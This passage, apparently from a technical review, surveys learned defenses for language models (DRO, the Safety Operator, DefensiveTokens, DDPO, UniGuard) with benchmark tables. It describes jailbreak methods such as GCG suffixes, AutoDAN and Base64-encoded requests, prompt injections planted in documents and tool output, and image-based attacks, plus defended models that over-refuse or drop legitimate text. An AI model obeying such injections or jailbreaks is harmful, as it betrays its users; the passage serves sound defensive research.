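This reduces an activation to four numbers. A logistic regression then predicts how often the model refuses a question from those four numbers:

f(x) = w · g(x) + b

The predicted probability of refusal is σ(f) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)), which increases with the score f. Moving an activation along the vector w raises f, so w is DRO's refusal direction.

Next, DRO turns the words of a hand-written safety prompt into embeddings and trains them as a soft prompt. Let s be the change in a question's refusal score when the trained prompt replaces the original one. The loss is:

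−ln σ(s) for a harmful question

−ln (1 − σ(s)) for a harmless question

Before training, s is 0 and both losses are 0.69. Suppose a new prompt raises the score by 2 for both kinds of question. The loss falls to 0.13 for harmful questions but rises to 2.13 for harmless ones, so the average rises to 1.13. If the prompt instead raises the score by 2 for harmful questions and lowers it by 2 for harmless ones, both losses fall to 0.13. The loss thus penalizes prompts that shift both kinds of question in the same direction, as hand-written prompts do.

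The objective has two more terms. One has the same form but uses a second regression, which predicts whether a question is harmful instead of whether the model refuses it. Most of the information about the question lies outside the four chosen dimensions, so the other term penalizes any movement of the activation there. Training takes 160 steps on the 200 questions.

The regression shows only that activations in a certain region correlate with refusals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) provided causal evidence, though for a direction computed differently, as the difference between average activations. Removing that direction from the activations effectively stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

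*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different categories of refusal, such as refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, but steering along any of them led to the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. This is to be expected, because steering pushes the activation in the same way for every request and so mainly changes c. A trained prompt could do better because its effect on the activation depends on the request that follows it.

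### DRO on eight models

Zheng and colleagues tested DRO on two sets of 100 harmful requests, both formatted unlike the training questions. They compared it with the hand-written prompt it started from and with ordinary prompt tuning, which trained the same embeddings on examples of good and bad replies. The figures below are averages over the eight models, with the Llama-2 safety prompt as the starting point. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model rates a model's replies above those of an older OpenAI model.

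| Measure | No safety prompt | Hand-written prompt | Prompt tuning | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, MaliciousInstruct | 46.9% | 9.8% | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Compliance, AdvBench | 49.4% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Compliance, AdvBench with GCG suffixes | 54.1% | 13.3% | 9.4% | 3.1% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 65.9% | 62.5% | 56.3% | 63.5% |

On 100 new harmless questions, DRO also reduced refusals from 7.1% with the hand-written prompt to 2.0%. It therefore reduced both kinds of error, which rewording a prompt seldom does. The benefit differed by model. Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 complied with 62% of the AdvBench requests under the hand-written prompt and 6% under DRO. Llama-2 already refused all of them, so DRO mainly helped by reducing its refusals of harmless questions from 19% to 5%.

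Removing only the refusal term from the loss left compliance close to the level of the hand-written prompt, at 7.8% on MaliciousInstruct and 10.0% on AdvBench. Removing only the penalty on movement outside the four dimensions did not increase compliance with harmful requests, but it lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 52.6%. Removing only the harmfulness term made no clear difference when training started from the Llama-2 prompt, but it raised compliance on AdvBench from 2.5% to 6.1% when training started from a shortened version of that prompt.

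*HARC* (2026) later gave a reason to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. It found that their activation directions are closely coupled in the middle layers and most separate in the late ones, and DRO takes its activations from the top layer. *HARC* hypothesizes that some jailbreaks exploit this separation by suppressing refusal while the model still represents the input as harmful.

DRO's GCG results are weak evidence of how well it resists jailbreaks, because the test was hardly more demanding than one with plain requests. Zheng and colleagues reused suffixes that had been optimized on Llama-2. Without a safety prompt, these suffixes raised average compliance only from 49.4% to 54.1%, and on Llama-2 itself they worked on just 2% of requests.

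*Defensive Prompt Patch* (2024), which proposes a competing defense, reports a harder test of DRO. With a DRO prompt on Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, attack success rates were 76% for AutoDAN, 56% for requests encoded in Base64 (a scheme that rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols), 28% for GCG, 8% for ICA, 2% for PAIR and 0% for TAP. The average was 28.3%, against 2.0% for the paper's own method, although DRO kept more of the model's usefulness. The competing defense's developers had an interest in a poor result for DRO, but the pattern is plausible because DRO trains its prompt on plainly worded questions, not disguised requests.

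The trained embeddings stay very close to those of the original words. For 18 of the 24 prompts that Zheng and colleagues optimized, replacing each vector with its nearest token recovered the hand-written text exactly. The improvement comes from small shifts in the embeddings that no sequence of words can reproduce.

### From a safety instruction to an operator

The Safety Operator replaces DRO's fitted regression with a quantity that follows directly from the activations. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, build on earlier work showing that text in a prompt has the same effect on a layer as a certain change to that layer's weights. Take the activation that enters one layer's feedforward block, the part that multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Call this activation A_clean when the model processes the user's request alone and A_safe when a safety instruction comes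 before the request. The block would compute the same result without the instruction if W became W × S, where:

S = I + (A_safe − A_clean) A_cleanᵀ / ‖A_clean‖²

I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. S, the Safety Operator, turns A_clean into A_safe. The more S differs from I, the more the instruction alters what the model computes. S is different for each request and each layer, even when the instruction stays the same.

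Real activations are far longer, but two numbers are enough for an example. Suppose A_clean is (3, 4) and A_safe is (5, 5), so the instruction shifts the activation by (2, 1). Then S is the matrix with rows (1.24, 0.32) and (0.12, 1.16). Applied to (3, 4), it gives (5, 5), as it should. Applied to the shift (2, 1), it gives (2.8, 1.4), which is the same vector stretched by a factor of 1.4. It leaves (4, −3), which is perpendicular to A_clean, exactly as it was. The operator therefore stretches space in a single direction, and the stretching factor is its eigenvalue, λ. There is a shortcut for computing it:

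λ = (A_safe · A_clean) / ‖A_clean‖²

In the example, this is (15 + 20) / 25 = 35/25 = 1.4. λ also equals the ratio of the two activations' lengths (here 1.414) times the cosine of the angle between them (here 0.990). An instruction with a λ of 1 produces no stretching, and Dherin and colleagues take a larger λ as a sign that the instruction influences the reply more strongly.

### The contrastive loss

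The aim is to make λ large for harmful requests and keep it near 1 for harmless ones, so that the instruction acts only when it is needed. The loss is:

loss = average over harmful requests of (−λ²) + ρ × average over harmless requests of (1 − λ²)²

The suppression weight ρ sets how much the second aim counts. Suppose a harmless request also has a clean activation of (3, 4), and the instruction changes it to (3, 5). Its λ is (9 + 20) / 25 = 1.16, and the penalty is ρ × (1 − 1.16²)², or about 0.119ρ. Including the earlier harmful request, the total is −1.96 + 0.119ρ.

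A milder instruction, with a λ of 1.2 on the harmful request and 1.02 on the harmless one, has a loss of −1.44 + 0.0016ρ. The stronger instruction has the lower loss when ρ is 1 (−1.84 against −1.44), but the milder one does when ρ is 10 (−1.42 against −0.77). Raising ρ should therefore reduce over-refusal but also reduce safety somewhat. The search computes λ at the last token before the reply begins and averages the loss over a range of layers.

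The eigenvalue λ rises whenever the instruction lengthens the activation along its existing direction, and the formula contains no term for refusal. It is an assumption that this lengthening strengthens the instruction's meaning rather than something unrelated. The instruction can also have an effect when λ is 1. For example, if it changed the activation from (3, 4) to (7, 1), λ would be exactly 1, although the shift is as long as the original activation. Dherin and colleagues respond that the two activations point in nearly the same direction in practice, with a cosine above 0.9. But by their formula, when λ is 1, a cosine of 0.9 still allows a shift 48% as long as the original activation. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether λ is a useful target.

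### Four forms of the instruction on Gemma 3 1B

Dherin and colleagues ran their main experiment on Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion weights. They combined the 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in JailbreakBench with 200 more pairs generated by Claude Opus 4.6, then split the 300 equally into a training set, a set for choosing among candidates and a test set. The harmful prompts are plain requests without jailbreaks, so ASR here means the share that the model answers. Some of the harmless prompts are borderline, such as a request for instructions for accessing an ATM remotely, which is not clearly a mistake to refuse.

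The starting instruction was a single sentence of 32 words, which a language model had written. Adding it lowered ASR from 26.53% to 13.81% and raised over-refusal from 11.59% to 19.59%. The search then tried to improve on this instruction in four forms:

- **Soft:** the search retrains the whole instruction as embeddings, as DRO does.
- **Mixed:** the words stay fixed, and the search trains ten vectors that follow them. This resembles DefensiveTokens, a defense against prompt injection, which has no fixed instruction.
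- **Raw tokens:** a GCG search finds ten ordinary tokens to put after the instruction.
- **Readable:** a similar search edits a 26-token sentence written by a person, with a penalty for improbable wording.

For each form, the researchers tried 16 values of ρ from 0 to 5,000. They saved versions at intervals during training and retested the promising ones on the test set, with five replies per prompt. The table shows versions that stood out in that test. The long instruction (275 words) comes from a separate experiment on the same model. The last column gives Gupta and Tanwisuth's d′, calculated from the two rates.

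| Instruction | ASR | Over-refusal | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.53% | 11.59% | 1.8 |
| Short, unoptimized | 13.81% | 19.59% | 1.9 |
| Long, unoptimized | 4.60% | 44.56% | 1.8 |
| Soft | 9.95% | 15.55% | 2.3 |
| Raw tokens | 11.00% | 16.00% | 2.2 |
| Readable | 10.85% | 18.77% | 2.1 |
| Mixed | 9.13% | 20.92% | 2.1 |
| DRO | 8.92% | 10.66% | 2.6 |

The three unoptimized conditions show the trade-off between ASR and over-refusal. Compared with no instruction, the long instruction reduced ASR by more than four fifths but nearly quadrupled over-refusal, and d′ was the same. The soft, raw-token and readable forms reduced both rates relative to the short instruction. The mixed form did not, because every version that lowered ASR also slightly raised over-refusal, though its d′ still rose.

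Both reductions were statistically significant for the soft and raw-token versions in the table, but only the reduction in ASR was significant for the readable version. The significance tests account for variation when the model answers the same 100 prompts again, but not for variation from the choice of prompts. A difference of four percentage points is about four prompts. Choosing the best of many versions by their test results also makes the chosen ones look somewhat better than they are.

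Of the versions that improved both rates on the selection set, 10 of 11 soft ones, 10 of 11 raw-token ones and 31 of 65 readable ones also improved both on the test set. The first two counts are less impressive than they seem because many of those versions are near-copies of one another. For example, five of the soft ones come from the last 25 steps of a single run.

The raw-token suffixes are gibberish, as GCG strings usually are. The readable ones are in broken English, and one begins "My safety and well-being are your top priority". Before the search edited it, the human-written sentence lowered ASR by 3.75 percentage points on the selection set but raised over-refusal by 5.96 points, again as Zheng and colleagues would predict for a hand-written prompt. Optimization removed the increase in over-refusal.

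Dherin and colleagues describe ρ as a continuous dial, which holds over the whole range. At values of 5 or less, training could push ASR below 2% and over-refusal above 50%, and at 1,000 or more the model stayed close to where it started. But ρ does not control the result precisely. Versions that improved both rates appeared at almost every setting, including a readable one at ρ = 0, where the loss does not penalize over-refusal at all. The result evidently also depended on when the researchers stopped training.

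### How it compares with DRO

Dherin and colleagues compared their method only with DRO, which they trained on the same data after adding a weight ρ to the harmless part of its loss. The version of DRO in the table did better than the soft form of their method in both columns, and its over-refusal rate was lower than that of the model without any instruction.

A likely reason is that the two losses treat harmless requests differently. The Safety Operator's loss pulls λ toward 1, which at best restores the behavior of the model without an instruction, including its 11.59% over-refusal rate. DRO's loss keeps rewarding movement away from refusal, with no such limit. At one setting, DRO reduced over-refusal to 7.80%, with an ASR of 11.19%.

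DRO is also less stable because it has no stopping point. With ρ at 0, it led to refusals of 61.53% of harmless prompts, and with ρ at 500 or more, its best versions had an ASR of at least 21.88%, well above that of the original instruction. Only 88 of its 137 promising versions (64%) held up on the test set. Dherin and colleagues consider this instability a weakness of DRO, but a provider needs only one good version and can test candidates before choosing. The stronger argument for the Safety Operator is that its loss also works on ordinary tokens, so a provider can paste a raw-token or readable suffix into any service that accepts text, which is impossible with DRO's vectors.

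### Larger models, longer instructions and other prompts

With the short instruction, the larger Gemma 3 4B already had an ASR of only 2.40%, so the useful gains were in over-refusal, which stood at 26.10%. All four forms produced some versions that lowered both rates. In the mixed form, 8 of 16 candidates did so, and the best of these reduced over-refusal to 17.60% with ASR almost unchanged. The paper reports identical rates for the 4B and 1B models without an instruction, to the second decimal place. This is probably a copying error, so the effect of the short instruction on the larger model is unknown.

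Starting from the long instruction on the 1B model worked less well. Retraining all of the instruction's roughly 380 embeddings on 100 pairs of prompts caused overfitting. Six of eight soft versions that had looked good on the selection set raised over-refusal on the test set by 17 to 45 percentage points. Raw-token suffixes reduced over-refusal by 8 to 22 points, but 15 of the 18 versions tested also raised ASR. The readable form did better, and 5 of its 16 versions lowered both rates. The best of them reduced over-refusal from 44.56% to 31.38%, with ASR at 4.34%.

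Tests on prompts from other sources were more informative. On AdvBench, 71 of the 97 short-instruction versions had a lower ASR than the original instruction. The soft form did best, with all 11 versions lowering the ASR. The ranking was reversed on XSTest, which includes safe requests that contain alarming words. With the original instruction, the 1B model refused 44.09% of those safe requests. Every soft version raised this refusal rate, to a median of 52.91%, and the mixed versions had a median of 58.10%. Only 3 of the 11 raw-token versions and 3 of the 65 readable ones lowered both the ASR and the refusal rate.

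The soft versions had reduced over-refusal on the test set, where most of the harmless prompts came from the same generator as those in training. Their failure on XSTest suggests that they learned to recognize that style of harmless prompt and became more sensitive to dangerous-sounding words in other prompts. Zheng and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they trained DRO on harmful and harmless questions with different formats. Its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 63.5% to 59.0%, which they attributed to features such as format that separate the two sets of questions but are unrelated to harm.

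Dherin and colleagues tested only Gemma models, the larger with 4 billion weights, and only single-turn conversations. They left benchmark comparisons with other prompt defenses, including RPO and DefensiveTokens, to future work. None of their prompts contained a jailbreak, so it is also unknown whether a larger eigenvalue makes an instruction harder for an attacker to override.

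## Five learned tokens against prompt injection: DefensiveTokens

When a model's input contains a prompt injection, the model should usually ignore the planted instruction and carry out the user's harmless request rather than refuse. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, trained five embeddings to produce this behavior and put them at the start of the input as a soft prompt. Against hand-written injections, the embeddings worked about as well as retraining the model's weights. Other researchers have since found that a model with these embeddings often leaves out text it should have processed, a problem the original tests missed.

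### Training five embeddings

The method assumes an input with two parts, an instruction from a trusted user and data from outside. The attacker can write anything in the data, and may know the instruction, the format and even the embeddings, but cannot change them. Training uses about 51,000 example tasks and has three steps:

1. Run the undefended model on every task and save its replies.
2. Leave half of the tasks unchanged, and insert an extra instruction into the data of the other half, using two styles of injection.
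3. Put five random vectors in front of each input and adjust them by gradient descent, with the model's weights frozen.

The loss is

−ln p(y | t, x)

where t is the five vectors, x is the input, with or without an injection, and y is the saved reply to the clean version of the task. Suppose the user wants a summary of a customer's email. In the injected copy, the email also tells the model to write a poem, but the target is still the original summary. On clean examples the loss therefore favors vectors that change nothing, and on injected examples it favors vectors that cancel the effect of the injection. Using the model's own replies as targets also preserves its style, which the reference answers in the dataset would have altered.

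Each embedding in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so the five tokens add 20,480 numbers to a model with about 8 billion weights. Training them took an hour on four data-center graphics processors. This takes no less compute than fine-tuning the weights, because the gradient still has to pass back through the whole model.

The provider adds the five embeddings to the model's vocabulary as special tokens, and each developer who builds on the model decides whether to include them. An email assistant that handles messages from strangers can use them, while an application that processes only its own company's text can omit them and get exactly the original model. One server can handle requests with and without the tokens in the same batch. A provider that fine-tunes the weights has to run a second version of the model to offer this choice.

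### Results on hand-written injections

Chen and colleagues tested the tokens on four models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Falcon3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) with five sets of injections. AlpacaFarm has 208 tasks, each with an injection that tells the model to print one particular word. SEP, with about 9,100 tasks, and TaskTracker, with about 31,000, have a different injection for each task. CyberSecEval2 has only 55 cases. InjecAgent, with about 1,000, measures whether text returned by one software tool can make the model call a malicious tool.

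The comparison includes three defenses that change only the prompt. The reminder is a sentence telling the model not to follow instructions in the data, and the sandwich repeats the user's task after the data. TextGrad searches for a better defensive prompt by having GPT-4o rewrite it over 150 steps. The other defenses, StruQ and SecAlign, change the model's weights. StruQ fine-tunes the model on the same kind of data as DefensiveTokens, updating either all the weights or a small set of added ones (LoRA). SecAlign also trains the model to lower the probability of the reply that the injection asks for.

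The figures below are averages over the four models. The win rate is the share of ordinary tasks on which a judge model preferred the tested model's reply over GPT-4 Turbo's. The other columns are attack success rates.

| Defense | Win rate | AlpacaFarm | SEP | TaskTracker | CyberSecEval2 | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 74.6% | 79.6% | 27.0% | 40.5% | 26.6% |
| Reminder | 27.4% | 58.5% | 73.6% | 27.2% | 32.7% | 33.3% |
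| Sandwich | 29.9% | 68.4% | 64.3% | 11.0% | 39.6% | 12.8% |
| TextGrad | 21.4% | 52.7% | 49.1% | 20.6% | 22.3% | 16.4% |
| DefensiveTokens | 29.7% | 1.7% | 4.3% | 0.24% | 10.9% | 5.2% |
| StruQ, LoRA | 29.6% | 0.7% | 4.6% | 0.24% | 16.4% | 1.5% |
| StruQ, all weights | 28.1% | 0% | 1.2% | 0.20% | 8.2% | 0.6% |
| SecAlign, LoRA | 28.7% | 0.6% | 14.0% | 0.51% | 18.2% | 2.0% |

The tokens clearly outperformed the prompts on average and came close to fine-tuning, with almost no loss in win rate. They fell furthest short of fine-tuning on InjecAgent, where Qwen2.5-7B accounted for about three quarters of the remaining attack success. The tokens reduced that model's attack success rate only from 23.5% to 15.8%, while repeating the user's task reduced it to 11.7%. The CyberSecEval2 averages are imprecise because a single case changes a model's rate by almost two percentage points. All of these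 attackers used fixed text. Attackers who optimized their injections with knowledge of the tokens succeeded far more often.

TextGrad's results varied widely by model. On Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the win rate from 32.7% to 13.8%, and the AlpacaFarm attack success rate was 97.6%, higher than with no defense. On Llama-3-8B, it stopped every AlpacaFarm injection, but the model's win rate on SEP tasks fell from 50.0% to 1.1%. These results are weak evidence about optimized text in general, because TextGrad relies on another model's suggestions and Chen and colleagues did not try a gradient-guided token search like the ones RPO and PAT use.

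### Text that the defended model leaves out

A model can resist an injection by treating the planted text as part of the document or by ignoring it, and a low attack success rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built 1,168 test cases in which the model's reply shows how it handled the text. In one case, the user asks for a list of all universities in a document, and someone has inserted the question of which state Stanford University is in. A model that follows the insertion answers "California". A model that correctly treats it as part of the document includes Stanford in the list, and a model that ignores it leaves Stanford out.

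| Model and defense | Followed the insertion | Processed it as data | Ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 50.2% | 7.7% |
| with DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 37.7% | 53.7% |
| with SecAlign | 0.7% | 67.0% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.2% | 54.7% | 18.6% |
| with DefensiveTokens | 3.1% | 31.8% | 56.5% |

(A reply can both follow and process the insertion, so rows need not add up to 100%.)

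DefensiveTokens nearly eliminated hijacking but made the models ignore the inserted text more than half the time, the largest increase in ignoring among the four defenses that Hermon and colleagues tested. In cases where the undefended Llama model had followed the insertion, Llama with DefensiveTokens processed the text correctly 26.8% of the time and ignored it 60.3% of the time. With SecAlign, the figures were 54.0% and 36.6%.

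How much this matters depends on the application. A translator that drops every sentence resembling a command produces a faulty translation, while an assistant that can make payments may do well to ignore anything suspicious. Hermon and colleagues put this as a threshold. If α is the probability that a passage is an attack, dropping it is the cheaper choice when

α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

where C_fid is the cost of losing a legitimate passage and C_sec the cost of a hijack. If a hijack costs 99 times as much as a lost passage, the system should drop anything with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. If a lost passage costs nine times as much as a hijack, the threshold is 90%. Being able to leave the tokens out is therefore worth more than the small drop in win rate suggests, although leaving them out also removes all of the protection.

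The tokens can also make a model ignore the user's own requests. *Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) retested them on Llama-3.1-8B with a sample of SEP cases in which an extra question appears either in the data, where the model should not answer it, or in the user's instruction, where it should. The model answered 91.3% of the user's extra questions without the tokens and 55.3% with them. With a version of SecAlign, it answered 78.7%. The drop with the tokens is likely because every second instruction in training came from an attacker, so the tokens could lower the loss by suppressing second instructions wherever they appeared.

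Penman also tested attacks that people had written in an online game to get past a model's access rules. Their success rate fell from 68.9% to 36.5%, a much smaller drop than in the original tests. For two groups of realistic injections in retrieved passages, the success rate fell from 59.0% to 3.0% and from 95.0% to 17.5%.

Penman's own defense, which also leaves the weights frozen, did better on all of these measures. It trains small networks that edit the model's activations only at the positions of text that the application has marked as untrusted. With this defense, the model still answered 89.3% of the user's extra questions, and 4.4% of the game attacks succeeded. Penman had an interest in this result, but the design may have an advantage because it uses the application's marking of untrusted text. Five tokens at the start of the input don't indicate where that text begins and ends,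 so the model has to infer this from the ordinary formatting.

### Sensitivity to the training setup

Chen and colleagues repeated the training, changing one choice at a time. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaFarm, where one successful attack out of 208 gives a rate of 0.5%.

| Setup | Win rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No tokens | 29.1% | 69.2% |
| Standard: five tokens at the start, learning rate 0.1 | 28.5% | 0.5% |
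| Five tokens at the end of the input | 5.1% | 0% |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 29.2% | 23.6% |
| Learning rate 1 | 27.2% | 3.4% |
| Starting from the embedding of a space | 27.0% | 2.4% |
| SecAlign's loss | 26.8% | 0% |
| One token | 28.4% | 0.5% |

Position had by far the largest effect on answer quality. With the tokens at the end of the input, no attack succeeded, but the model hardly ever produced a good answer. In these left-to-right models, later tokens attend to earlier ones, so tokens at the start can influence how the model represents the whole instruction and all of the data. Tokens at the end can influence only the reply, which they immediately precede, and that may be why they disrupt it so badly. Chen and colleagues also suggest that tokens at the start have more control, but they explain this by saying that those tokens can attend to everything after them, which reverses the direction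 of attention.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered more for security than for answer quality. With one token and a learning rate of 0.01, the attack success rate was 71.6%, no better than with no defense. A suitable learning rate depends on the number of tokens. At 0.1, twenty tokens gave a higher attack success rate (7.7%) than five, and they needed a learning rate of 1 to reach 0%.

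One token was enough for both Llama models but not for the other two. On Falcon3-7B, the attack success rate was 70.2% with one token, 4.8% with five and 0.5% with twenty. The win rate fell from 30.7% without tokens to 28.3% with twenty. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate was 38.9% with one token and 1.0% with five. Five is therefore a compromise between these four models, and a provider with a different model would have to find out how many tokens it needs.

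SecAlign's loss works well for fine-tuning but not for training so few parameters. With one token, it stopped every attack but lowered the win rate to 18.7%, and with twenty, the win rate was 19.6%. Chen and colleagues think a few embeddings cannot learn the harder objective of also suppressing the injected reply.

Results vary less when the standard training is repeated. Five runs with different random starts gave attack success rates between 1.5% and 4.2% on SEP. The provider can also measure the result before releasing the tokens, so a bad setting wastes some computation but doesn't put users at risk.

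### Embeddings that nobody can type

The trained embeddings are much larger than those of ordinary tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, their average 1-norm (the sum of the absolute values of an embedding's numbers) is 4,332, about 127 times the vocabulary's average of 34. The largest 1-norm of any ordinary token is 47. Chen and colleagues take this as a hint that finding vocabulary tokens that defend equally well is almost impossible.

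Most of the embeddings' size comes from their starting values, which are drawn from a standard normal distribution and have an average absolute value of about 0.8. An embedding of 4,096 such numbers has a 1-norm of roughly 3,270 before training, 96 times that of an ordinary token, and training adds only about a third. The large starting size may still help training find a good solution. Lester and colleagues found that soft prompts for ordinary tasks did best when they started from the embeddings of real words, but here the random start was better. Chen and colleagues suggest that small embeddings must grow before they reach the region where good solutions lie.

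The vectors' size does show that nobody can reproduce them by typing, since typed text yields only vocabulary embeddings. By contrast, DRO's trained vectors stayed so close to real words that most of its prompts could be read back as the original text. The distance between the embeddings does not show whether some string of ordinary words could produce the same behavior as DefensiveTokens. The best evidence that words fall short is the poor performance of the three prompts in the comparison, but none of those came from a gradient-guided search.

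### A trial in augmented democracy

In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (October 2026), Gudiño-Rosero tried the tokens on a task where ignoring the attacker is harder. Augmented democracy is the idea of using software agents to let citizens take part in more decisions. A language model takes the opinions of about five people on a question such as whether Scotland should leave the United Kingdom, and writes a statement of their consensus. The opinions come from a 2023 experiment in Britain. The attacker is one of the participants, who submits text meant to push the statement toward one side. Some attacks are direct orders to the model, and others use emotional appeals, invented statistics or false authorities.

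Gudiño-Rosero measured how often a single attack changed the statement's position (agreement, disagreement or ambiguity). With undefended Llama-3.1-8B, this happened in 57.9% of cases. For the defended version, Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned the model to prefer the statements it wrote without an attack, then added twenty tokens, or 81,920 numbers, trained on 25,000 examples. An attack still changed the position in 46–47% of cases, about the same as with SecAlign++, a newer form of SecAlign.

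A three-step pipeline did better, at 20.2%. It removes opinions that a separate model identifies as attacks, converts each remaining opinion into a position and a list of reasons, and then uses a model trained to count the positions before writing the statement. Even without an attack, the pipeline changed the statement's position in about 15% of cases.

The difference between this task and the original tests probably explains part of the gap. A model summarizing an email can ignore a planted order completely, but a model writing a consensus statement should take account of what each participant writes, and an invented statistic in an opinion contains no separate instruction to ignore. The thesis also ran the model with its weights compressed to 4 bits, after training the tokens at higher precision. It tested the fine-tuning and the tokens together, so their separate contributions are unknown.

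### One embedding per query: DDPO

DefensiveTokens are the same for every input, as are the strings and prompts of RPO, PAT and DRO. Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization (DDPO) instead computes a new embedding for each query. Obidov, Yu and colleagues designed it to defend against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker (*Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, 2026).

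DDPO first picks the layer where the last input token's activations for harmful and harmless prompts are least similar by average cosine. In the five models tested, this layer lay between 62% and 81% of the way through the network. At that layer, a small two-layer neural network computes one new vector from the last token's activation. DDPO inserts this vector after the user's text as an extra position for the remaining layers, and reuses it throughout the model's reply. Obidov and colleagues kept the model's weights frozen and trained only the small network, using a weighted sum of a refusal loss on harmful prompts and a loss on helpful answers to harmless ones.

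The harmful training examples were 50 jailbreaks, some made with GCG and some written by people. The tests used 230 new prompts for each of nine attack types, seven of which were absent from training. The table gives average attack success rates, including those for a version that inserts one fixed, learned vector at the same layer.

| Model | No defense | PAT | RPO | DRO | Fixed vector | DDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
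| Llama-3-8B | 6.8% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 12.3% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 59.5% | 62.1% | 58.0% | 40.1% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| Vicuna-13B | 35.4% | 21.3% | 3.0% | 16.2% | 47.2% | 0.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.6% | 8.7% | 3.5% | 6.1% | 9.5% | 1.4% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 71.2% | 69.3% | 71.4% | 62.9% | 79.3% | 1.0% |

DDPO had the lowest average on every model, and the difference was greatest on DeepSeek and OpenChat, which had little resistance of their own. Models with DDPO also seldom refused harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as one from a student who had "bombed" a test and wanted help with an apology. They answered 93.2% to 97.8% of 500 such requests, while Llama-2 without a defense answered 69.4%. Vicuna with RPO had a low attack success rate largely because it refused so much, answering only 11.8% of the harmless requests.

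The figures for the older methods may make them look worse than they are. Obidov and colleagues report that PAT lowered Llama-2's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 50.2% to 38.1% and RPO lowered it to 39.3%. The developers of both methods had measured almost no change on the same model, so the training or the test must have differed.

The comparison with a fixed vector is fairer because both versions used the same training data and layer, but they differ in size as well as in whether the vector is fixed. For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the fixed vector has 4,096 adjustable numbers, while DDPO's network has about 4.2 million. The fixed vector made three of the five models easier to attack than they were with no defense, which suggests that its training went badly. One fixed embedding at the start of the input stopped nearly all AlpacaFarm injections on two Llama models,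 though with far more training examples and against a different kind of attack.

A computed vector may still work better against jailbreaks, because a fixed vector must have opposite effects on harmful and harmless requests and depends on the later layers to distinguish them. DDPO's small network can distinguish them itself, much as a classifier would, and produce a different vector for each. An attacker could therefore try to make that network treat a harmful request as harmless. Obidov and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model's weights, but they report no attack optimized against the network. DDPO is also harder to deploy than DefensiveTokens, because the provider has to change the computation between two layers instead of adding five entries to the vocabulary.

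## Protective noise and overlays on images: UniGuard and Attack as Defense

The defenses for language models described so far change text, embeddings or activations, but not images. They can therefore miss harmful requests to vision-language models, because an image can contain a request that the accompanying text never spells out. In a typographic attack, the image shows a harmful phrase in ordinary lettering, and the text asks for details about it. In a perturbation attack, the attacker optimizes the image's pixels. UniGuard, from 2024, adds learned noise to every image, while Attack as Defense (AsD), from 2025, covers part of every image with a semi-transparent pattern. Both also add text, and both greatly reduced attack success on LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023. It is less clear how much the optimized pixels contributed, because blurring worked as well as UniGuard's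 noise and AsD's pattern did almost nothing on its own.

### How UniGuard trains its noise

Oh, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *UNIGUARD*, began with a single image that an existing attack had optimized to make LLaVA-1.5 produce harmful text. The attack can set pixels to any value, so they treat such images as the worst case. They then searched for noise that makes 574 harmful sentences from AdvBench less probable when the model receives this image. If v is the attack image, n the noise, s the system prompt and c₁ to c₅₇₄ the sentences, the search is:

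min over n of [ ln p(c₁ | s, v + n) + … + ln p(c₅₇₄ | s, v + n) ]

Each value in n must stay between −ε and ε. The search runs projected gradient descent for 5,000 rounds. Each round uses a different sample of the sentences and a step size of one brightness level.

RPO and PAT raise the probability of a refusal, whereas this objective does not specify what the model should write instead of the harmful sentences. It can also be improved indefinitely. If the noise lowers a sentence's probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹², the logarithm falls from −23.0 to −27.6. Lowering the probability again to 10⁻¹⁴ reduces the logarithm by another 4.6, although the model was already extremely unlikely to write that exact sentence. A refusal loss, by contrast, approaches zero as refusal becomes certain.

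The objective doesn't include harmless images either, so only ε, the limit on how much the noise can change each pixel, protects the model's performance in ordinary use. Oh and colleagues tried limits of 16, 32 and 64 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

UniGuard tests two options for the text. One is a string of 16 tokens, found by swapping tokens after the noise was in place. The other is the hand-written sentence "DO NOT include harmful content in your response". The attack image stays the same throughout the search, so UniGuard does not train against an attacker who adjusts to the noise.

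### UniGuard on LLaVA-1.5

The main test paired new images from the same attack method with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to elicit toxic continuations. An automated classifier scored each reply for toxicity, threats, profanity, sexual content and attacks on someone's identity. Oh and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any score exceeded 0.5. The test measures offensive language, so politely worded instructions for a crime could count as safe.

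| Defense on LLaVA-1.5 | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 81.6% |
| Slight blur | 39.0% |
| Image compression | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuning on safety data (VLGuard) | 33.4% |
| UniGuard noise alone, limit 32 | 53.7% |
| UniGuard noise alone, limit 64 | 38.8% |
| Optimized string alone | 56.2% |
| Hand-written sentence alone | 67.4% |
| Noise and optimized string | 25.2% |
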